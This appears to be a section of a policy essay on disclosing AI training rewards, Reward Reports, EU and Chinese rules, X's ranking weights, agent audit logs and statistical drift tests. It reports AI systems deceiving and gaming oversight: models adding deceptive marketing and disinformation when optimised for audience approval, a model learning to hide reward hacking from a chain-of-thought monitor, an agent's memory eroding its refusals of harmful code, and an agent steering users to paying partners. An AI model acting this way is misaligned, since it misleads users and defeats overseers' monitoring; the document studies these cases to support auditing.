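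El and Zou's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The underlying results are less dramatic in two of these cases.

| Headline pair | Source of the gain | Source of the harm figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning: audience chose it in 56.3% of contests with the untrained model | Llama, text feedback: 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches |
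| Vote share +4.9%, disinformation +22.3% | Llama, text feedback: 54.9% of contests | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning: 5.70% to 6.97% of statements |
| Engagement +7.5%, disinformation +188.6% | Qwen, text feedback: 57.5% of contests | The same trained model: 1.66% to 4.79% of posts |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, and nobody bought anything or voted. The harm figures are relative increases from a low starting point, so 14.0% more deceptive marketing means about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The sales and election pairs also combine one trained model's gain with another's harm. For Llama alone, a 6.3-point gain in sales came with 5.7% more misrepresentation, and a 4.9-point gain in elections came with 26.2% more disinformation. The mismatch therefore overstated the harm in sales and understated it in elections. The social media pair comes from a single model,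 whose false posts rose substantially, from 17 per thousand to 48.

El and Zou applied five measures of harm to each of the two models, and harm rose in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under text feedback even though its posts became more popular. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled with the same reward, training method and kind of audience. This matters for disclosure because a description of the reward would not have shown which model would become less truthful.

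Training barely improved the success of Qwen's sales pitches, by 0.1 points with one method and 0.5 with the other, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27%. If misrepresentation rose simply because it helps pitches succeed, success should have risen more. This kind of training may instead make a small model more careless with facts, whichever messages it imitates. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate that effect from the effect of competition.

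The simulated audience is another limitation. Its members choose once, from text alone, and never receive the product. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description did not mention the material. A real customer might return the case or leave a bad review, but the simulation modelled neither, so it may overstate the long-term benefit of deception. The audience's taste in sales pitches seems realistic, however. El and Zou asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience preferred it 55.9% of the time. El and Zou did not run this check for campaign statements or social media posts.

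### A penalty on the wrong text

El and Zou's reward worked as they described it, even if its side effects were hard to predict. A developer can also be mistaken about what its reward measures. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking.

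Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures for a small run that did not contribute to any production model. During the run, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, so it seemed to be discussing shortcuts much less. But features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

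These percentages have different bases, so the figures here are all per 100 shortcuts at the start of the run. If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 to 126 by the end, and the number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement, even though the total had risen.

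Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention hacking. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway as the model became familiar with the tasks.

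If Google had published a list of rewards for this run, based on its design documents, the list would have included a penalty for shortcuts, and everyone involved would have believed it. A reader relying on the list would have expected the model to become more honest, but in practice the penalty fell partly on admitting to shortcuts.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought ("CoT"), to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood, an AI safety research group, suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that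 these accidents are the main reason. The case is therefore evidence of how easily a developer can misdescribe a reward, but provides little evidence about the effect on behaviour.

Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have exposed the fault. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%, though the reader would need to know what to look for. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. For faults this rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that alters only the written reasoning and checks whether the score changes. An auditor could use the same test to confirm that a disclosed reward works as described.

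### Change through memory

An agent can also change when nobody is training it. Shao and colleagues, whose refund agent began overpaying customers after one high rating, also tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent went through three rounds of software repair tasks, then summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code with and without those notes, using the same model weights in both tests. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Its rate of producing the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

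Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%. It is less certain that the agent's experience caused the drop in refusals. The experiment compared notes with no notes, and any long block of coding advice might make a model more likely to write whatever code it is asked for. Giving the agent a guide of the same length written by engineers would test that.

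The team wrote 40 cases by hand. Each gave the agent a history in which a convenient action had earned good feedback, then a new request for which that action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. Dabas and colleagues' stress test with stored preferences supports the general finding, but it tested a different failure and is not a replication.

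Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually when training changed a model's weights, whereas the refund agent had changed abruptly. They studied models that set themselves coding problems and train on their attempts to solve them, measuring safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training. The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original rate. A disclosure for these models would describe a reward for coding but would not mention any effect on safety.

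### What disclosure exposes and what needs a test

| Change | What a reward disclosure would have shown | What would have revealed the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | A new signal for user approval | A sycophancy test on the old and new versions |
| False posts by audience-trained Qwen | A reward for being chosen, the same as for Llama | Checking posts against the source articles |
| Google's silent shortcuts | A penalty for shortcuts, wrongly described | Inspecting what the penalty applied to; looking for shortcuts in the solutions |
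| Safety loss in self-trained models | A reward for coding | Harmful requests at intervals during training |
| Refund and coding agents' memories | No change in training; at most, that the refund agent sees customer ratings | The original tests, repeated with the current memory loaded |

Disclosing the reward would have revealed a change only in the GPT-4o case, and even there it would have pointed to a risk without showing that the model had become sycophantic. Disclosure is still useful because it suggests what to test. A reward for user approval is a reason to test for flattery, and a reward for sales is a reason to check product claims. Disclosure does not help with side effects that have no obvious connection to the reward, such as the loss of safety in models trained on coding, so developers also need to run a standard set of tests whatever the reward.

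Changes to weights and changes to memory need different testing schedules. A developer can test new weights before release, but memory changes while the agent works, so the deployer has to test it. Frequent tests let Shao and colleagues trace the refund agent's change to a single refund. A shop that tested every three months would still find the fault, but its agent might have overpaid customers for most of those three months.

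A list of rewards would also help an auditor decide which test results to trust. OpenAI relied on thumbs ratings to judge a model it had just trained on them, and anyone searching the reasoning in Google's run would have been reading text that the penalty had already altered. An auditor who knew which measurements had been used in training could judge the model on others.

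## Reward Reports and laws that ask what a system optimises for

Auditors need companies to list their rewards in a usable form and keep the list current. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard form for systems that their owners keep adjusting after release. Laws in the European Union and China already require some companies to describe what their systems optimise for or how they rank things, but not to publish exact weights. Twitter (now X) has published its ranking weights voluntarily.

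### What a Reward Report contains

Developers often publish a model card, a short standard description of a model and its test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new card for each version would not be enough, because a card does not record why the designers chose a method, what they expected from it or what evidence would challenge their assumptions. A Reward Report covers these questions in six sections. The last column gives invented answers for the kitchen shop's refund agent.

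| Section | What the company records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward applies, whom to contact | The shop; star ratings since January |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, other metrics it watches, known failures | Settle complaints; ratings rewarded; refunds outside policy watched |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake, and how they can contest a decision | Customers, staff and the marketplace; appeals go to staff |
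| Implementation | How it builds and scales the reward, and how data flows back | Ratings reach the agent through its stored notes |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use | 1,000 old requests, rerun with the current memory |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what forces an update, a change log | Monthly, or when refunds outside policy pass 4% |

The most useful field in a Reward Report may be the one for oversight metrics, which the company tracks but leaves out of the reward. The company must also explain why it left them out. For GPT-4o's April update, an empty field would have exposed the lack of a test for sycophancy.

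Gilbert and colleagues call the report a living document because the company revisits it on a schedule and whenever something triggers a review, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a group with the power to demand an audit doing so. Each entry in the change log records what changed, when and why, and what the company has learned since the previous report. Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the main difference from other kinds of documentation.

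They also want the report to cover effects outside the system, such as customers learning from the agent which complaints bring refunds. In *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an Interconnects blog post on the earlier white paper that introduced the idea, Lambert adds that a system can push costs onto others because of the period over which it counts its rewards. For example, customers rate the refund agent minutes after a conversation, long before the shop does its accounts.

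Reward Reports are meant for engineers, users, other affected people and regulators. It will be hard to serve them all with one document, since a customer mostly needs to know how to appeal and a regulator needs the details of the reward. The template also does not require the numbers an auditor would want, only a description of how the designers scaled the parts of a reward, and the company fills in every answer itself.

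Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports for four systems: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. BlenderBot 3 let users flag bad replies, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Working with Meta's designers, the team raised questions that the model card did not settle, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. The Reward Reports website names no company or public body that has adopted the format. Because Gilbert and colleagues also proposed the format, their examples show that outsiders can fill it in with a developer's help, but not that developers will do so on their own.

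### Legal duties to state objectives

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a Reward Report. Under Annex IV, providers of high-risk systems must document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. Annex XI has nearly the same wording for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside agents. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from Annex XI unless the model poses systemic risk.

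The public sees neither document. Providers of high-risk systems show theirs to national authorities and, in some cases, to the bodies that assess the system before sale. Developers of general-purpose models must give theirs to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Firms that build products on a model receive a shorter set of information under Annex XII, which leaves out what the model optimises for. A company that supplies a shop with an agent could therefore fully comply with the Act and never learn that the model's developer trains on customers' ratings.

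Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems to users in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". A platform can comply without giving any numbers, for instance by writing that replies matter more than likes because they reflect greater interest. Regulators can demand that very large platforms explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, and these platforms must also be audited every year.

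Article 5 of the 2019 platform-to-business regulation has a similar rule for sellers. Marketplaces must set out the main parameters that determine ranking and why these matter more than others. If sellers can pay to influence their ranking, the marketplace must also describe the effect of paying. The kitchen shop should therefore be able to learn that its star rating affects its place in search results. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws overlap with it.

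Since March 2022, China has required filings from recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching the service, a provider must file the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. It must report changes to the filing within ten working days. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, receives the self-assessment, while the public gets a short account of the algorithm's principles, workings and purpose. The deadline for changes is useful, and the AI Act has no equivalent: it requires companies to keep their documentation up to date but does not set a number of days.

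These laws also suit agents badly. The ranking rules cover what a platform rewards, and the AI Act's annexes cover what a developer builds a system to optimise for, but neither requires anyone to explain how those rewards and objectives interact in an agent that reads its own ratings.

### Two posts scored with Twitter's weights

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. For each viewer and each post, trained models predict the probability of several actions. The post's score is

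S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight Twitter gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today describes the largest positive weight, 75, as the one for a reply that the post's author then engages with. On the negative side, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for feedback such as "not interested" and −369 for a report.

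Suppose Twitter is ranking two posts for one viewer, and the chance of every action outside the table is zero.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 30% | 0.150 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 5% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
| Total | | | 0.205 | | 0.101 |

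Post A ranks higher even though the viewer is three times as likely to like post B and twice as likely to reply to it. The 0.1% predicted chance of a report lowers post B's score by as many points as a 73.8% chance of a like would add. The posts would tie if the predicted chance of a report were about 0.07%, so their order depends on a difference of about 0.03 percentage points in a prediction that outsiders cannot see.

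Readers can easily misinterpret such weights. When X published new ones in August 2026, with −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, people concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At those averages, reports subtract less than half of what likes add (0.234 against 0.5). A company that publishes weights should therefore also publish the typical size of each prediction.

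### What X has published since

The 2023 weights went out of date quickly. Twitter stored them separately from the code because it adjusted them so often, and Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the published file once. A reply was worth 27 retweets in the first version, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, and 13.5 in the later one.

X published the code of a new system in January 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A release in May still lacked the numerical weights, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. X included them on 13 August, along with its filtering rules and the code it uses to train and run its ranking model. It also began testing a tool that lets some users download a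 summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' reach, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

X was still disclosing the weights in December. Mick, a user who reads every release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" has changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty shrank from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, although Mick presents it as growing. A log that reported only the change to "not interested" would have misled readers about the direction of the change, which is a good reason to publish all the weights together each time.

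X also adjusts the weighted sum to get the final score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five of these adjustments in the August code. For example, X multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and by about 0.44 for an author's third post in the same feed. With the August weights, post A scores 0.120 and post B scores 0.066. If post A is the third post from an account the viewer doesn't follow, its score drops to about 0.039, below post B's, so a list of weights without these adjustments would give the wrong order.

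Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. Mick found that one switch controlling this was missing from the public code, and could only guess that it was on. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the code. Reviewers could do this by taking a random sample of real feeds with their logged predictions, recalculating the scores and comparing the resulting order with the order in the feeds.

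The code has helped researchers even without such a check. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights hardly reduced the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. Li and Gao blame the way the system adds signals together, which lets many quick likes make up for a lack of considered replies. The simulation used a substitute for Twitter's trained model, so the size of the effect on the real platform is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a disclosure should explain how signals combine as well as how much each one counts.

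### Objections to disclosure

Companies can argue that their rewards are trade secrets. X's example only partly weakens this argument, because a model developer has more to lose from disclosure. A competitor cannot reproduce X's feed from the weights without X's data and users, but a rival could directly use a developer's mix of rewards, which may be the product of years of expensive experiments. The platform-to-business regulation offers a workable compromise by requiring companies to state the main parameters and their relative importance without revealing the algorithm. Developers could do the same in public and give exact weights to authorities, which the AI Act already requires to protect trade secrets in the documents they obtain.

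Publishing a formula also helps people to game it. Mick's thread ends with a long list of what X's algorithm rewards and penalises, which serves as advice for gaming it. Narayanan says that platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it, though he doubted that Twitter had enough engineers left. X's labels for posts that fish for replies are one such defence. Antipov describes another, in which a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. A group therefore cannot lower a post's ranking simply by sharing a link to it and reporting it together. JOPR warns that mass reports might still affect moderation or later training.

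Agents make it easier to game published ranking weights. Mick uses Claude to read X's releases, and a seller's agent could read a marketplace's new weights and rewrite thousands of listings the same day. Publishing exact weights is therefore safer for signals that are hard to fake, such as purchases that customers keep, than for one-click votes. The platform-to-business regulation already lets companies withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, enable people to deceive consumers by manipulating results.

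A harder problem is that many rewards have no short description. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's Grok model in ranking was unclear. X at least has explicit weights. The main reward for a language model often comes from a second neural network, called a reward model. To build one, a developer asks people to choose between pairs of answers, then trains the network so that

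P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the score the network gives an answer. Nobody writes down what r favours. "Human preferences" would be an accurate description of the reward, but two reward models that both fit it could treat flattery very differently.

The developer can still disclose who made the choices and what instructions they had, and let an auditor run the reward model. The auditor might write 500 pairs of answers that differ only in flattery and calculate the average difference in reward, flattering minus candid. A clearly positive average would mean the reward pushes the model towards flattery, whatever the developer intended.

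Documents also go out of date, as X's frequent changes show. Keeping published weights current is mostly a technical problem. If a company publishes directly from the file its live system reads, the public copy changes when the system does, and the software that stores the file keeps a dated history. A person still has to update the explanations of why a company chose a reward. China's ten-day deadline would suit those explanations better than a yearly review.

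Finally, even an accurate and current disclosure doesn't show what a system has learned. El and Zou's two models responded differently to the same reward. A study of X, described in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, found that the better the algorithm predicts users' behaviour, the further its choices move from the values those users say they hold. The weights alone could not have shown this. The evaluation section of a Reward Report addresses part of this problem, because designers use it to report test results and any unexpected behaviour they have observed since deployment. A law that required only the list of rewards would leave out both kinds of evidence.

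### Different access for different readers

Most of these objections concern who sees the information. A company could give each group of readers what it needs:

- **The public** would get every reward signal, its source, its rough importance and a dated log of changes.
- **Deployers** would also learn which signals from their own customers the developer uses in training, and would get notice before that changes. This would fill the gap left by Annex XII.
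- **Auditors** would get exact weights, access to the reward model and a sample of real scored cases, so that they could check the public description.
- **Regulators** would get the same access as auditors, plus the power to demand internal design records and order corrections.

Confidential access achieves nothing if nobody looks. A developer hands over its Annex XI documentation only when an authority asks for it, so a poor answer could go unnoticed for years. X's public code, by contrast, quickly attracted researchers, bloggers and critics whom no regulator had appointed. The public version should therefore disclose as much as it can without helping people game the system or revealing trade secrets, and the confidential versions should cover the rest.

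### Payments from merchants

An agent that shops for someone may also earn money for the company that runs it. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, August 2026), describes a hypothetical AI travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. It also gives a real example, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, whose users are not told how it weighs Amazon's own products, profit margins and advertising relationships against their interests. The brief shows that customers would have trouble finding out whether Amazon's agent steers them badly, but not that it does so.

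Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers and deployers to disclose referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing that could influence an agent's decisions. They do not think disclosure is enough, because it helps only people who have alternatives and the time and skill to evaluate what is disclosed, and an agent's user may never see the options it rejected. They therefore propose a duty of loyalty, at first in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to act in the user's interests within the task they accepted, and could not steer users towards commercial partners in ways that materially harm those interests.

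Whether such payments belong in a reward disclosure depends on what counts as a reward. A referral fee goes to the company, and the agent may have no information about it. The fee clearly becomes a reward signal if the company trains the agent on revenue or adds commission to the score that ranks hotels. But the company could also test two versions of the agent on real customers and keep whichever earns more, in which case the fee would shape the agent's behaviour without appearing in any formula. Gilbert and colleagues' template covers this case because it has designers report the metrics they use to tune a system, even those left out of the reward.

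The disclosure should therefore include payments, in a separate entry that states who pays, what they pay for, and whether the money affects training, ranking, instructions or the choice between versions. The platform-to-business regulation already requires something similar of marketplaces that let sellers pay for a better ranking. A company that says its fees have no effect should still have to declare them, because an auditor can test that claim.

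For example, an auditor could run 1,000 hotel requests with the commission data visible to the agent and again with it removed. If partner hotels won 620 bookings the first time and 540 the second, and repeated runs showed that chance rarely produced such a gap, the commission data would account for about 80 bookings. This test would miss a preference that training had built into the model's weights. To find that, the auditor could swap the names of partner and non-partner hotels while leaving prices, locations and reviews in place. If the bookings shifted with the names, the agent would be favouring partners for reasons unrelated to what they offered the traveller.

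## Records and tests that make a change in behaviour auditable

An auditor can test whether commission data affects an agent's hotel bookings using only the current agent. Drift is harder to test because the auditor must compare the current agent with an earlier version that may no longer exist. This requires records of the earlier version and enough cases to tell a real change from chance. Most proposals for agent records are meant for working out what happened in a single incident, so they supply only part of what a drift audit needs.

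### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier labels an agent's actions so that other parties know they are dealing with an agent and, in stricter versions, which one. It can point to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and the people responsible for it. In real-time monitoring, software checks actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs.

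Monitoring does little to reveal slow drift, because it catches only problems that are recognisable at the time. One improper refund to an angry customer looks unremarkable, and a rise in the rate of such refunds from 2% to 20% shows up only in stored records. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could also note changes to the agent itself, such as new weights. They do not call for any of these measures to be adopted immediately, partly because of the privacy risks.

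Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor must establish about a single action:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context (such as earlier attempts and approvals), ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is how well the record is protected against alteration. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, the log cannot show whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it has. For example, a log of the kitchen shop's refunds that gives every amount but no purchase dates cannot show which refunds fell within the 30-day limit.

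Such records need not slow an agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Their evidence that today's agents lack adequate records is less direct, because the 617 findings from their scan of six open-source projects were security weaknesses, such as tools that accept unchecked input, rather than missing records.

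A log of completed actions can also omit early signs of trouble. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emailed updates to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. When its instructions included the eligibility rules, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs but emailed any of them in only four (the paper elsewhere says two). In most runs, a log of sent emails would have shown no sign of these searches.

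### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's guidance is the most detailed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent. It also advises companies to set alert thresholds, prevent records of failures from being deleted, and keep testing after release in case the model drifts. Companies should also decide in advance which events trigger a review, such as a model update, a change of tools or unusual behaviour.

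IMDA gives no sample sizes or numerical thresholds. It also suggests a lighter review for minor changes "such as prompt refinements", which could let important changes through. In Voroshilov's simulation, removing the sentence stating the eligibility rules raised the number of runs with improper emails from four to 13 out of 15, with the same model and data. A company should test an edited instruction before deciding the edit is minor.

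The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a February NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, but set no requirements. The proposed project would cover agents inside a company's own systems but not external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a marketplace has to deal with. In March, NIST (2026) listed as open questions how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

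Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January. The report suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor and interpret agents' logs and to intervene if necessary, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. In May the ICO (2026) said it would produce dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

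None of these documents requires a company to make drift auditable. Binding rules cover parts of the problem. For example, the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and trading rules require identifiers for algorithms.

### What a drift audit needs

For the refund agent, an auditor would need:

- A version identifier for each of the model, the instructions, the memory and the tools, recorded with every action. The shop should save the instructions and memory themselves as well, since a version number is useless once the file has gone.
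- A baseline, including the January agent's actual answers. The model's provider may retire that version, after which nobody can run it again.
- A fixed set of test requests, to show whether the agent responds differently to the same input.
- A regular random sample of real conversations, because customers may start making requests that the fixed set does not include.
- A threshold, chosen in advance, at which the shop must act. Otherwise the shop could look at the results first and then decide that the change was acceptable.
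- Records that neither the agent nor the shop can alter unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues rank methods of protecting records against alteration. Their scale runs from no protection, through append-only logs and hash chains, to digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A digital signature lets an outsider check who vouched for the record.

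These methods stop an agent from editing its own history, provided it has no access to the signing key. They are weaker against the shop, which could rewrite the log, recompute the chain and sign it again. A simple remedy is to send the latest hash to the marketplace or the auditor every day, so that later changes to anything logged up to that point can be detected. The shop could still leave out an embarrassing entry from the start, so an auditor should compare the log with the marketplace's own record of refunds.

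Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that keeps append-only records of every model call, tool use and safety decision. The agent produced 24,035 log entries in 23 days for one operator, or about 1,000 a day. If the shop's agent handled 5,000 conversations a month and each took up two megabytes, a generous estimate, a month's records would total ten gigabytes and cost less than a dollar a month to store. People's time is more expensive, and IMDA warns that companies struggle to extract anything useful from such large logs.

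Privacy is the more serious objection. A complaints log contains names, addresses and sometimes much more. Chan and colleagues note that providers increasingly promise business customers not to log their data at all. But a detailed log may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use to reveal slow effects. Chan and colleagues would limit how many records each party can see and how much detail those records contain, and would allow access to identifiable data only for a compelling reason.

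A drift audit can work with limited data. The fixed tests can use invented customers, and a few hundred real conversations a month, with names removed, would often be enough for the sample. If the shop stores the text of conversations separately and puts only the hashes in the log, it can delete a conversation at a customer's request without breaking the chain. The auditor would then know that a record had existed but not its contents.

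### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A dispute from 2023 shows how a test can correctly detect a change and still mislead people about what changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy on one task, saying whether a number was prime, fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people concluded that the model had become much worse at mathematics.

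Every number in that test was prime. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, and reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that the model had never really been able to identify primes and had only changed its default answer. When Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The critics were right about the original test, but slightly more than the default answer may have changed.

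The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which made otherwise working programs fail. This drift would have broken any software that ran the answers directly, but it was not evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

The refund agent's test set should therefore include both requests it should grant and requests it should refuse. If every test request broke the policy, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

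Newer methods look for any change in a model service, whether or not it affects a chosen task. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a reference copy of the model. Their statistic is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the reference copy, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is an average. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. With this method the researchers found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of the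 weights Meta had released.

A shop using a closed model has no reference copy, but it can compare this month's answers with saved ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) proposes a much cheaper check for services that reveal the probabilities behind their answers. The check requests a single word or word fragment and tracks its probability over time, which can detect even one step of further training. Tests this sensitive also react to changes that make no practical difference, so they are best used as a daily check, with the shop running its slower refund tests when a change is detected.

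### How many runs it takes

Suppose the shop has promised to act if improper refunds reach 4% of out-of-policy requests, up from 2% in January. The number of runs it needs in each period is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates are p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 independent runs each in January and June.

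Bigger changes take far fewer runs to detect, and about 50 per period would reveal the shop's actual rise to 20%. Rarer failures take many more, with about 23,500 runs per period needed to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. For failures that are both rare and serious, investigating every case makes more sense than waiting for a significant change in the rate.

The shop has only 300 out-of-policy requests on file, which gives it roughly a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 4% if it treats January and June as separate samples. Comparing the two agents request by request works better. Suppose the January agent granted six of the 300 and the June agent grants those six plus six more. Treated as separate samples, 6 and 12 out of 300 could easily differ by chance (p = 0.15, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed). But all six changed outcomes went in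 the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, if nothing has changed. The advantage disappears if the agent is erratic. If nine requests had switched from refusal to refund and three from refund to refusal, p would be 0.15 again.

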